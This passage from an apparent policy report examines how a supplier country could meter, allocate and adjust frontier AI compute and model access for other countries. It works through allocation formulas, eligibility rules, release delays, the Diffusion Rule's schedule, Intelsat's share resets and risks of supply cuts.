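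The response to distillation should be proportionate. Chan argues that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain China's progress. On that view, suspending a thousand suspicious accounts would be reasonable. Cutting a country's allocation because some of those accounts were registered there would harm many honest users, and the people behind them could open new accounts elsewhere.

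### Cloud providers as record keepers

Most of these checks depend on records that cloud companies already have. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed giving the companies formal duties, much as governments require banks to identify customers and keep records of payments. The companies would secure their systems, record how much compute each customer used, verify certain facts about customers and their work, and sometimes cut off those who broke the rules.

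The paper argues that a provider can do much of the metering and checking without reading its customers' data. Billing records and basic technical measurements can show how much compute a job used and probably whether it was training or inference. For a national allocation, that could be enough to confirm that a country received its chip-hours and did not use inference capacity to train a large model.

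But a provider can't confirm what data went into a model, or whether someone ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Confidential computing may eventually help, according to the paper, because it encrypts data so the provider can't read it while the hardware produces proof of what it ran. The paper also predicts that some customers will disguise their work, and warns that AI companies could move to countries with weaker oversight if only a few governments take part.

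The proposal covers companies that rent out hardware for customers to use as they like. It leaves out services that sell access to a finished model, so under an enterprise license the developer would have to keep the records itself.

Foreign governments have reason to be wary of metering even if nobody reads their prompts, because a sudden rise in a defense ministry's use could reveal that it was preparing for something. An agreement could limit the supplier's government to seeing monthly national totals, and let an auditor acceptable to both sides open detailed records only when there was evidence of a violation. This would protect routine work, but it would also make a distillation campaign harder to notice, because the evidence would be in the detailed records.

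When the paper appeared, the United States was starting to adopt part of the idea. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The November 2026 rule brings back some of the identity checks by requiring data centers to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. To tell whether it has passed the threshold, an operator also has to know how much computing power it provides to Chinese companies.

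The rule requires more than identity checks when a data center relies on its exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products for an online store. The data center then has to know what its customer is running. A provider that can tell training from inference may still struggle to tell a recommender from a chatbot, since both can run as inference on the same chips. The provider may have to accept the customer's word or ask to see more of what the customer is running.

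## How could each country's allocation be set?

Once two governments can measure an allocation, they still have to agree on its size, and a supplier dealing with dozens of countries will want a rule for setting it. The table shows how much the choice of rule matters by dividing 100,000 H100-equivalents among four invented countries. In column order, their economies are worth $1 trillion, $100 billion, $3.1 trillion and $800 billion. The amounts for past use and contribution are also invented.

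| Basis | Large poor country (300 million people) | Small poor country (30 million) | Large rich country (60 million) | Small rich country (10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per country | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Population | 75,000 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 2,500 |
| Economic size | 20,000 | 2,000 | 62,000 | 16,000 |
| Past use | 10,000 | 1,000 | 65,000 | 24,000 |
| Contribution | 5,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 45,000 |

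The small rich country, which might make chip equipment, gets 18 times as much when allocations are based on contribution as when they are based on population. The small poor country gets the most when every country receives the same allocation.

### Countries, people and economies

Equal shares require only a list of countries, but governments could dispute it. The European Union could count as one recipient or 27, and Taiwan's place would be a diplomatic problem. Equal shares also give very small countries more compute than their people can use. A country of 500,000 people with 25,000 H100-equivalents would probably rent most of them to foreigners. Once a larger country had used up its own allocation, a company from that country could open a subsidiary in the smaller one to get more compute.

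Dividing by population favors large, poor countries. Population data are easy to find, although governments would have a reason to overstate their numbers to get a larger allocation. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), points out that the cost of running models rises with the number of users in each country, while the cost of training them doesn't. Population is therefore a sensible basis for allocating compute to run models, but a poor one for allocating compute to train them. A country of 300 million doesn't need 30 times as much compute as a country of 10 million to train the same model.

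Many people also can't use AI yet because they lack internet access. About a third of the world's population has no reliable access, and only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023 (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, 2025). Basing allocations on the number of internet users instead of residents would reduce waste, but it would give less to the countries already furthest behind.

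Allocating by economic size favors rich countries, whose firms can probably use more compute right away. Governments can't easily falsify their national accounts by much, but they can argue about which exchange rates to use. Prices are low in many poor countries, and adjusting for this can make their economies look two or three times as large.

### Past use

An allocation based on past use favors countries that adopted AI early. It causes the least disruption at the start, because nobody loses access. The data on past use come from developers and cloud providers.

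An allocation based on past use is easy to game if countries know in advance which period will count. Suppose a country uses 10 billion tokens a day, and the supplier announces that next month's use will determine allocations for three years. The country could double its use by running pointless jobs. At $10 per million tokens, the extra 300 billion tokens would cost only $3 million and would nearly double its allocation. If every country did the same, their shares would not change and the money would be wasted.

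Britain's shared research computers create a similar incentive. Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR-Compute*, found that operators almost always charge for the computing time researchers reserve, whether or not the machine does useful work. This rewards researchers who ask for more than they need.

The supplier could prevent a rush by using a period that ended before it announced the rule. But that would penalize countries that could not afford the models at the time, or where developers did not offer them.

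### Security need and contribution

A rule based on security need would favor countries that face frequent attacks and those whose software or infrastructure matters to many others. A government could support its claim with records of attacks and a list of critical systems, but it would want to keep both secret, so the supplier would have trouble checking them. Every ministry would also have a reason to call its own systems critical. Close allies that already share intelligence could review each other's claims in private. Other countries would probably have to accept a simpler measure, such as the number of hospitals and power stations.

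Allocating by contribution is simplest when everyone contributes money. SURF, the Dutch IT cooperative for research, is due to host a small quantum computer bought jointly by a group of European institutions and EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing partnership. The group and EuroHPC each pay half the cost and get half the capacity, according to *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (Lane, Mittal and Torres-Knoop, 2026).

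A country's contribution can also determine how early it gets access. The US-led program to develop the F-35 fighter jet placed allies in three tiers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* explains that the tiers reflected how much each country paid, how much technology it received and its place in the order of access. In AI, a top-tier country might get a new model on release day, three months before a lower-tier country, even if both had the same amount of compute.

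Many countries would rather contribute something other than cash. The same paper lists chip-making equipment from the Netherlands, cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia, and AI researchers from Britain and Canada. T20 South Africa's *Unlocking AI capacity in low and middle income countries* (2025), a policy brief for the G20, recommends that governments agree on how to value contributions of data, compute and expert time. Without such a standard, every country would choose the method that made its own contribution look largest.

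Chip-making equipment is especially hard to value. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories can't do without, but its customers already pay for them. If the Netherlands also received compute for these sales, it would in effect be compensated twice. If its allocation depended on how much the AI supplier would lose without the machines, the Netherlands could claim almost any amount.

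Countries that contribute the most compute to a shared pool may also want to write its rules. *Compute as Power* (Connerly, 2026) reports on a discussion of such pools at Duke University. It concluded that a pool needs clear rules on membership, contributions and allocation, and that it may do little for poorer members if the largest contributors can dictate the allocation.

### Auctions and credits

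In an auction, countries would bid for compute and the supplier would need to know very little about them. An auction favors rich countries and those with profitable uses. Bidders could agree among themselves to keep prices low, or a large company could bid through a poorer country and use the compute itself.

A supplier could reduce wealthy countries' advantage by giving countries credits to bid with instead of money. ACCESS, a US program, already gives researchers credits to exchange for time on different computers, at rates based on benchmark tests, according to Zachariadis and colleagues. If countries had similar credits, one could spend them on chips for a weather model while another bought tokens for its schools. But the supplier would still need one of the other rules to decide how many credits each country got.

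### The formula in Forethought's draft

The most specific published formula comes from a proposal for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) presents it as unfinished work and expects many of the details to be wrong. It divides the project's equity as follows:

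- 52 percent for the United States
- 15 percent for the other eight founding members together: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany
- 23 percent for sale to other countries, companies and individuals
- 10 percent for countries "in good standing", half of it split equally and half by population

This formula divides ownership of the project, and therefore its profits, but not compute. Countries in good standing that don't join would also get cheap, restricted access to models through an API, but the draft doesn't specify how much access they would get.

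The formula for the last 10 percent can still show how a mixed rule would divide compute. For a country with population p, where N countries with a total population of P are eligible, the share is:

5% × 1/N + 5% × p/P

Suppose 100 countries with a combined 5 billion people are eligible. Each gets 0.05 percent from the equal half. A country of 10 million has 0.2 percent of that population, which adds 0.01 percent, for a total of 0.06 percent. A country of 1.4 billion has 28 percent of that population, which adds 1.4 percent, for a total of 1.45 percent. The table applies these shares to a hypothetical total of 10 million H100-equivalents.

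| Population | Share of total | H100-equivalents | Per thousand people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.0505% | 5,050 | 10.1 |
| 10 million | 0.06% | 6,000 | 0.6 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.45% | 145,000 | 0.1 |

The country of 10 million gets almost six times as many chips per person as the country of 1.4 billion. If 10,000 chips could serve 10.8 million people who use AI only for conversation, as assumed earlier, the smaller country's 6,000 chips would serve about 65 percent of its population, while the larger country's 145,000 would serve 11 percent.

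Who counts as a country also matters for the equal half. The draft invites "economic areas" to join and names the European Union as one. If the EU's 27 members were among the 100 eligible countries, they would together get 1.35 percent from the equal half, compared with about 0.07 percent if they counted as one country.

A mixed rule could also include contribution, but governments would then argue over the weights. In the four-country example, suppose 20 percent of the compute were split equally, 40 percent by population and 40 percent by contribution. The large poor country would get 37,000 H100-equivalents and the small rich one 24,000. Moving ten points of weight from population to contribution would reduce the large poor country's allocation by 7,000 and increase the small rich one's by 4,250. Governments would therefore probably calculate what they would get under different weights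 before choosing a principle to support the ones they prefer.

### Which countries are eligible?

Whatever the formula, a country would get an allocation only if it were eligible. Under Forethought's draft, a country is in good standing if it hasn't tried to train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations without the project's permission, and hasn't launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. Most countries could easily pass the first test because they couldn't afford to train such a model. The second would be harder to apply, since governments often deny responsibility for cyberattacks.

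Members would decide disputed cases by a two-thirds vote, weighted by equity. If all the equity carried votes, the United States could block any decision but would need other members' votes to approve one. The United States and all the other founders would together have 67 percent of the vote, just enough to approve a decision. In practice, a country's good standing would depend heavily on its relations with Washington.

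Eligible countries might also gain from keeping others out. Suppose 20 of the 100 countries, with a combined population of 1 billion, lost their good standing and the reserve stayed at 10 percent. A country of 10 million people would then have its share rise from 0.06 to 0.075 percent. A supplier could remove this incentive by adding the excluded countries' shares to the reserve instead of dividing them among the remaining countries.

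Alignment with the supplier is also better suited to deciding whether a country is eligible than how much it receives. This criterion favors allies, and evidence might include defense treaties, export-control laws and how well a country enforces those laws. A government could game it by passing export-control laws and ignoring violations. The supplier could also abuse it by labeling a country unfriendly to gain leverage in another dispute.

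Alignment can also change quickly. In December 2024, the Carnegie Endowment described an approach, popular with some US security officials, that would share advanced AI only with a small group of allies: Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. It would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By July 2026, the United States was letting approved buyers in the Emirates import advanced chips without a license.

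### What is the supplier trying to achieve?

The best basis for an allocation depends on why the supplier is sharing. Dennis and colleagues describe three broad motives: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination (a country's ability to develop and regulate technology for itself), and geopolitical aims, which they divide into four. The table lists a basis inferred from each.

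| Motive | Basis it implies |
|---|---|
| Growth in poorer countries | Population, with more for low-income countries |
| Technological self-determination | A minimum for every country, preferably in compute it controls |
| Adoption of safety standards | Eligibility for countries that follow the standards |
| Less racing to build powerful AI | More for countries that could otherwise build it themselves |
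| Collective security | Security need, sometimes even for rivals |
| Stronger partnerships | Alignment and contribution |

These motives can conflict. Rewarding countries for not racing favors those that look able to race, so a government might start an expensive AI program mainly to be rewarded for stopping it. Dennis and colleagues add that in some models of competition, countries race more when a leader shares its technology, because those behind then have a better chance of winning. Collective security can justify sharing with a rival, as when the United States gives China data that help prevent satellite collisions, but a partnership program would exclude the rival.

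Later work gives more reasons to allocate by population. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. This fits allocation by population better than allocation by contribution. One of their five arguments rests on human rights and basic needs, and they accept that it loses its force once those needs are met. It could justify compute for clinics and schools in a poor country, but not for automating offices in a rich one.

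*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution and technology transfer with a third aim, preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. A country could therefore have a strong claim based on need but fail a security test. It might then get a weaker model or supervised access instead of its own chips.

Fairness alone isn't enough to decide how to set allocations. Lane and colleagues cite the view that a fair division satisfies claims in proportion to their strength, but people still have to agree on which claims count. Zachariadis and colleagues found no agreed definition of fairness even among people who manage or support shared research computing, though only ten people answered their survey.

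### Should poorer countries get a share?

A rule based on contribution and alignment with the US would leave out most poorer countries, because they have little money or chip equipment to contribute and many are not close US allies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* warns that the concentration of compute and investment could entrench global inequality. Forethought accepts that its list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks such a group may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control of AGI.

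Forethought argues in its defense that suppliers will share only where they gain. A scheme that requires the United States to give up scarce chips for nothing will probably never start, and then poorer countries get nothing. Dennis and colleagues also expect that giving chips to other governments will often go against the interests of the leading AI countries. They think shared pools of compute or subsidies for particular developers are more feasible.

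This is a good prediction of how governments will behave, but it doesn't make the result fair. It could also include more countries than an allies-only scheme would. Advocates of wider exports told Carnegie that excluded countries might stop cooperating on AI safety or turn to Chinese suppliers. The case for Forethought's 10 percent reserve also rests partly on self-interest, because countries that benefit from the project have less reason to steal its models or build unsafe ones.

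If allocation relies on self-interest, a poor country with no AI program, large market or rival supplier has nothing to bargain with. Governments that want to include such countries will probably have to pay for their allocations as aid. A small minimum would cost little. At $3 per chip-hour, 1,000 chips for each of 50 countries would cost about $1.3 billion a year. But the money would do little good where few people are online. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed an international partnership to bring advanced AI to underserved societies, and saw weak infrastructure and a lack of training as major obstacles. For some countries, network connections and training may be worth more than a larger allocation.

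Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized economies to pool their compute, data and researchers and build frontier models together. Even if the project never caught up with the American developers, a credible plan could help its members bargain for larger allocations.

### Dividing the allocation at home

A government that receives 10,000 H100-equivalents has to divide them among users with very different needs. The table gives one possible split.

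| Users | H100-equivalents | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Government services | 2,000 | Budget office |
| Critical infrastructure | 3,000 | Cybersecurity agency, according to risk |
| Research | 2,000 | Scientific reviewers |
| Firms | 2,500 | Open sale or auction |
| Emergency reserve | 500 | Cabinet, after an attack or disaster |

National supercomputers already combine several routes like these. The Dutch Research Council evaluates large applications to use Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer, while researchers can request small amounts of compute directly from SURF. Lane and colleagues explain that institutions can also sign contracts or help pay for the machine. India plans to offer more than 38,000 AI chips through a shared platform, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*.

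Careful review might take so long that a better model is available before a committee approves a project. Zachariadis and colleagues describe British allocation rounds that last months, with individual reviews taking 60 to 100 person-hours. They recommend a faster route for some users. A country could, for example, approve small requests within days and review only large ones in full.

Favoritism is most tempting when the government sells compute below the market price. If a firm gets 500 chips year-round at a discount of $1 per chip per hour, it saves about $4.4 million a year. A minister could give that discount to a friend's firm without it appearing in the budget. Charging firms the full price would remove most of the temptation, and the government could use the revenue to subsidize hospitals and universities. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that public spending on compute may mainly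 benefit private companies, either because they use the machines or commercialize the research.

A single organization could also end up controlling a country's access to frontier AI. One proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation* is to transfer a model's weights to licensed companies or public agencies, which would sell access within their countries. If only one company had a license, it could overcharge its competitors or refuse to serve them. A government could license at least two companies, or require a sole licensee to serve every qualified customer on the same terms.

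Publishing how much compute each recipient requested, received and used would make favoritism easier to spot. Intelligence agencies would need an exception, but a parliamentary committee could check their use in private. If a well-connected firm kept getting 500 chips and used only 50, its competitors would have evidence for a complaint.

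## How could allocations be adjusted over time?

An allocation agreement needs terms for replacing the model as well as for changing the quantity of licenses or compute, because the model will soon be out of date. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, had Mythos 5 by June, and was offering Mythos 5.2 by the end of November. By then, a country whose agreement named only the first version would have been two versions behind.

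### Successor models

The simplest contract term gives the country each model's successor, but the developer decides which model counts as the successor. NewsTimes' *No Longer a Fable, Not a Myth Either* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a more commercial version of Mythos's underlying architecture, with additional safeguards. If Anthropic had promised a country its "newest model" in June 2026, it could have supplied Fable 5 and kept Mythos 5 for others.

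A safer clause would give the country the most capable model that the developer supplies to the same kind of customer at home, rather than a model specified by name. A Portuguese power company, for example, would get whatever American power companies get.

Some users will also want to keep the old model for a while. A tax office that has spent months testing its software with one model can't switch to a new one the day it's released. But the old model takes up chips that the developer could use for the new one, so the developer will probably want to charge for keeping it available or limit this to a few months.

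### How long may foreign users wait?

A clause could let the developer release a model at home first but limit how long it could delay the release abroad. How much a delay matters depends on how often new models appear. The table assumes a new model every four months.

| Delay abroad | Time with the newest model | Time one model behind | Time two models behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 75% | 25% | 0% |
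| 3 months | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 6 months | 0% | 50% | 50% |

A three-month limit may sound short, but the country would be behind for three-quarters of the time.

The clause also has to define which release starts the clock. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that the US executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary preview for the US government before any other trusted partner gets a model. A limited release to vetted customers may follow, and general sale may come much later or never. If the clock started only at general sale, a country could still be waiting for the first Mythos, which Anthropic released only to selected organizations. It would be better to start the clock when the first private customer in the supplier country gets the model.

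### Are foreign users getting weaker models?

A Chicago Policy Review article argues that the United States is moving toward "export-grade intelligence", in which different countries get different versions of the same American models. It cites arms exports as a precedent, since the United States has sometimes kept its best equipment and sold allies a capable but more controlled alternative. Unlike the seller of a fighter jet, which changes little after delivery, the provider of a hosted model can keep changing its performance, tools and safeguards, so a country could get the full model when it signs and a weaker one a year later.

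The table shows the main differences that have occurred so far.

| Case | What differed | Did it depend on nationality or location? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The US government barred foreign nationals for 18 days | Yes, but Americans lost access too |
| Mythos 5, late June 2026 | More than 100 American organizations got access | Yes |
| GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 8 at the latest | About 20 government-approved companies got it first | Yes |
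| Fable 5's safeguards | A weaker model answers sensitive requests | No |
| AI chips for China, since January 2026 | US rules allow some sales of older chips | Yes |

Graylin and Rosenwasser write in Lawfare that Americans lost access in the first case because Anthropic couldn't sort users by national origin in real time. A developer that wanted to run a separate foreign version would have the same problem unless it checked users' identities first.

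The clearest case of a weaker export version is in hardware. The think tank IFP (2026) notes that the Nvidia and AMD chips the United States may now approve for China are one generation behind each company's newest designs. But China is a rival, and these are chips, not models. In none of the model cases did allies get a weakened version of a model that similar American customers could use in full. Customers differed in whether and when they got a model, so capability tiers for allies are still a forecast.

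The forecast is plausible enough to justify a clause on equal treatment. The AI Diffusion Rule contained a similar provision. Under BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, approved companies would be barred from selling API access to models only if computing in the United States faced equivalent restrictions. That text was still in the published regulations in August 2026, two months after the order against Anthropic's foreign users. Because it was a condition for data center companies and not a commitment to any country, a recipient would want its own version in a signed agreement.

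Foreign firms can get worse access even when the same rules apply to everyone. Fable 5 sends sensitive requests about cybersecurity and biology to Opus 4.8, a more limited model, wherever the user is. If American security firms find it easier to qualify for a version with fewer safeguards, foreign firms will get the weaker answers more often. An agreement could set the same vetting standards and decision deadline for American and foreign firms.

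Suppliers also have a commercial reason not to weaken exported models too much. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis firm RANE, warns that American restrictions could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. An export version has to be better than what the customer could get elsewhere.

### The Diffusion Rule's schedule

The simplest way to change a quantity is to write future amounts into the agreement. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) raised the limit for each nationally approved company in each country on the following schedule, with H100 equivalents rounded.

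| Period | Limit in TPP | About how many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 million | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 950 million | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1.27 billion | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1.90 billion | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2.69 billion | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3.48 billion | 220,000 |
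| 2026, fourth quarter | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

These are totals, so a company that had installed 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 could have added 20,000 the next quarter. The limit rose eightfold in two years, which was a good guess, since Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world's AI compute would grow six- to ninefold over 2025 and 2026. But the limit would then have stayed the same throughout 2027, whatever happened to the world's supply.

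A country's standard allocation was fixed at 790 million TPP for three years. This was more than the limit for a single approved company in the first quarter of 2025, but less from the second quarter on.

A fixed national total rewards whoever orders first, whereas a company with a rising limit can plan its purchases and gains nothing by buying early. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, called the national cap a "starting gun" and warned that startups and late movers might find nothing left. The supplier could have slowed the rush to order by releasing a third of the total each year.

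The rule also let an approved company replace chips that it lost, broke or resold, because those chips no longer counted toward its limit. But a country would not have regained any of its allocation when chips failed, because BIS planned to count all the chips it had licensed for that country since the start of 2025.

### Indexes and triggers

An agreement can tie future amounts to an index instead of guessing them. A fixed share, for example, ties them to total compute. The Diffusion Rule used an index to decide which models' weights needed an export license. Perkins Coie explains that the rule exempted any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best openly published model. Each stronger open model would therefore have exempted more closed models without a new decision by officials.

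Using an index reduces the need for negotiation, but it gives developers and governments a reason to influence the index. The rule measured capability by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, so a developer that wanted to export a model could argue for benchmarks that favored its case. A government that wanted to keep its controls could discourage companies from publishing strong models.

A trigger changes the allocation when a particular event occurs. Under the Diffusion Rule, a government's security assurances could double its country's allocation. A security breach could reduce it, but a severe penalty would encourage people to hide breaches. If the whole country could lose a third of its compute because of a stolen password at one ministry, the ministry might not report the theft. It would be better to suspend only the affected organization if it reports the theft promptly, and to cut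 the national allocation only if the government conceals it.

The supplier may also want to hold back a model that turns out to have a dangerous capability, such as helping users make a biological weapon. But a supplier short of chips could falsely claim such a danger to limit the recipient's access. An agreement can make this harder by requiring the supplier to apply the same restriction to similar customers at home, naming who tests the model, and setting a date when the restriction ends unless tests confirm the danger.

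### What if shares follow use?

A periodic review could give more compute to countries that use more. Suppose four countries each hold 25,000 H100-equivalents but have useful work for only 20,000, and the supplier sets next year's shares equal to this year's shares of total use. If each country uses only what it needs, each keeps 25 percent.

If one country runs pointless jobs on its idle 5,000, it uses 25,000 of the 85,000 used in total, or 29.4 percent, and gets that share of the 100,000 next year. The table shows what happens if it keeps using its full allocation while the others use only what they need.

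| Year | Wasteful country | Each other country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 2 | 29,400 | 23,500 |
| 3 | 32,900 | 22,400 |
| 4 | 35,400 | 21,500 |
| 5 | 37,100 | 21,000 |

If one of the four countries ran pointless jobs, its allocation would approach 40,000, twice what it needs, and the other three would have almost no spare capacity. If they noticed and did the same, all four would keep their 25 percent shares and waste a fifth of the compute.

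The rule also penalizes efficiency. If one country found a way to do the same work with 10,000 H100-equivalents instead of 20,000, its share of use would fall to 14.3 percent, and its allocation for the next year would shrink by more than 10,000.

The supplier could instead average each country's shares over the past three years. One year of waste would then raise the country's next allocation by about 1,470 rather than 4,410. But that year would stay in the average for three years, so the total gain would be the same.

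Averaging can even increase the gain from waste when total compute is growing. If total compute and every country's needs grew 2.5-fold a year, the country would gain 11,000 extra H100-equivalents for a year from one wasteful year under the simple rule. Under the three-year average, it would gain 3,700 in the first year, 9,200 in the second and 23,000 in the third. Compute would probably be cheaper by then, which would offset some or all of the difference.

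An average works much better against a short burst, like the single month of doubled use described earlier. That month would raise the country's 36-month average by less than 3 percent.

Charging for chip time deters long-term waste better. At $3 per chip-hour, running pointless jobs on 5,000 chips for a year would cost $131 million. The country would get about 4,400 more chips the next year, but it would have to pay for those too. Even if it had useful work for them, the waste would pay off only if each extra chip-hour was worth more than about $6.40 to it.

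The charge discourages pointless jobs only if it is close to the market price. It also fails if the country pays for reserved chips whether or not it uses them, because pointless jobs then add nothing to the bill. In that case, the supplier can let countries decline an increase and charge them for whatever they accept. A country that doesn't need 29,400 chips would then have little reason to pay for them, unless it expected its needs to grow or hoped to resell the capacity.

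### Intelsat's yearly shares

Intelsat, which ran a global satellite communications network, combined investment shares based on use with charges for service. It was founded in 1964, and its permanent agreements took effect in 1973, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The permanent treaty, dated 1971, set each member's investment share according to its percentage of all use, and required the same rates for everyone who used the same type of service. The shareholders were mostly national telecom agencies and companies.

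The operating agreement of Intelsat explains how the yearly reset worked:

- Every March 1, Intelsat recalculated the shares from members' charges for use over the previous six months. It ignored use that a member had paid for on fewer than 90 days.
- No member's share could fall below 0.05 percent, even if it used nothing.
- A member whose share was due to rise could ask for a smaller increase or none, but only if other members agreed to take more.
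- Members whose shares rose paid those whose shares fell, at a price based on the recorded cost of Intelsat's assets after depreciation and debts.

If the assets were worth $400 million by this measure, a member whose share rose from 2 to 3 percent would have paid $4 million. It would also have had to provide 3 percent of any new capital, on which Intelsat aimed to pay a return.

A larger share did not entitle a member to more satellite capacity. Members applied for capacity separately and paid for what they used. A member that sent pointless signals would have paid for them and then had to buy a larger stake. It could have gained some influence, because votes and board seats depended on shares, but at a high cost. The United States had less to gain than others, because the permanent agreements capped its votes at 40 percent however much it used.

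The formula let shares change without a new negotiation each year. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, based on estimated telephone traffic. By 1996, its member company, Comsat, held 19 percent of the investment, still the largest share, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. These figures measure different things, and the first predates the yearly resets, but they show how much the American position had changed.

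Governments that shared data centers could copy this arrangement by using each country's share of use to decide how much it pays toward the next one. That would avoid the reward for waste in the four-country example, but the governments would still need another rule for who gets compute during a shortage.

### Unused capacity

If the supplier permanently takes back whatever compute a country leaves idle, officials will find something to run before the deadline so they can keep it. To avoid this, the country could be allowed to lend idle chips to the developer overnight or for a month, get a refund, and keep its claim to them the next year.

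Unused allocations of chip imports are easy to carry forward, because a buyer can place its order later. The Diffusion Rule allowed this within a country's three-year total, but the exemption for small orders reset each calendar year, so buyers lost any unused amount. Reserved inference is harder to carry forward because nobody can store an idle chip-hour. If twenty countries shared 100,000 chips and each saved a fifth of its January allocation for February, they could together demand 120,000 chips in February. The supplier would have to keep spare chips or limit how much countries could carry forward. An expiry date on saved capacity would also help, though it would bring back some of the rush to use capacity before a deadline.

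Countries could also trade their allocations. A country with 5,000 spare chips could rent them to another for $131 million a year at $3 per chip per hour, which would give it a reason not to leave them idle. But trade would encourage governments to ask for more than they need and sell the rest, and richer countries could buy up much of the supply. The supplier would probably want to approve each buyer.

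Trade also conflicts with basing shares on past use. If the buyer got credit for using the chips, the seller would lose part of its next allocation, so it might run pointless jobs instead of selling. Crediting the use to the seller would remove that problem, but the seller could then keep an allocation it never needed.

### How often should governments review an allocation?

A new model may be outdated within months, while a data center can take years to plan and build, so one review schedule can't suit both. Access to new models should be automatic, because a yearly meeting would come too late. A full renegotiation would be even slower. Talks on Intelsat's permanent agreements began in February 1969, and the agreements took effect four years later, enough time for twelve generations of models if a new one came out every four months.

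Changes to compute allocations require longer notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the Diffusion Rule's three-year schedule was meant to give companies predictability, but the schedule set no amounts after 2027 because security needs, world politics and the AI industry were changing. BIS and three other departments were to review later allocations every year. If the rule had survived, a company planning in late 2026 to open a data center in 2028 would not have known how many chips it could put there.

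A rolling schedule would keep the notice period constant. At each yearly review, the governments would set the amount for the third year ahead and leave the amounts for the next two years unchanged. For example, the review at the end of 2027 would set the amount for 2030. The governments could still agree to an increase sooner, but a cut would take effect only after two years unless one of the agreed triggers applied.

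The supplier would take a risk, because it can't be sure how much compute it will have in two or three years. A shorter notice period might be enough for reserved inference, since the country isn't equipping its own data center. A country that is building one would need the full two years. It should state its request in TPP or H100-equivalents, because the chips it will install in 2030 may not exist yet.

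## Can the recipient country rely on its allocation?

Two years' notice of a cut gives little protection if the supplier can ignore the agreement. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht separates three risks for a country that imports frontier AI: suppliers could raise prices, restrict supply or cut the country off. Each risk needs a different defense. For example, a second American vendor helps against a price increase but not against a US government order that covers both vendors.

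### Higher prices

Leicht compares this risk to dealing with an inconvenient software company, which could raise its rates or drop the full-strength model from next year's contract. A country is best protected if it can switch providers, so Leicht recommends building software that works with more than one model. Countries that host data centers should also avoid terms that tie them to one developer.

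Enterprise licenses can fix the price of a seat until the contract ends, but they don't necessarily fix the usage limit. If the developer halves the limit, the country pays twice as much for the same work. Reserved compute is safer because the contract fixes both the price and the quantity.

The price can still rise sharply at renewal. Suppose a country pays $3 an hour for each of 10,000 chips, or $263 million a year, and the provider asks for $4.50 in the next three-year contract. The country would pay $394 million more over three years, and it will probably accept the increase if moving to a rival would cost more. It could bargain better if it had split the capacity among contracts that end in different years and had already tested a rival's model. A country that owns its chips has already paid for them, but the developer of a closed model could still charge more for the right to run it.

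### Squeezed supply

Leicht compares the second risk to the one posed by OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. Providers could hold back capacity to keep prices high, or move chips to domestic customers or a large training run. Countries can't stockpile AI capability as they can oil, and they would struggle to prove that a claimed technical problem was an excuse.

An agreement should therefore state who loses capacity first. Suppose a developer has 1 million H100-equivalents for customers. Domestic customers use 800,000 and foreign allocations take up the other 200,000. A failure then removes 15 percent of the total. The table shows what each group keeps under three rules.

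| Rule | Domestic customers | Foreign allocations |
|---|---|---|
| Equal percentage cuts | 680,000 (down 15%) | 170,000 (down 15%) |
| Domestic customers first | 800,000 (no loss) | 50,000 (down 75%) |
| Foreign allocations first | 650,000 (down 19%) | 200,000 (no loss) |

If domestic customers had priority, a 20 percent shortage would leave foreign users with nothing. Giving foreign users priority would reduce domestic customers' supply by only about four percentage points more than equal cuts would. But an American developer would find it hard to defend putting foreign users first, so equal cuts are probably the best terms a recipient could get.

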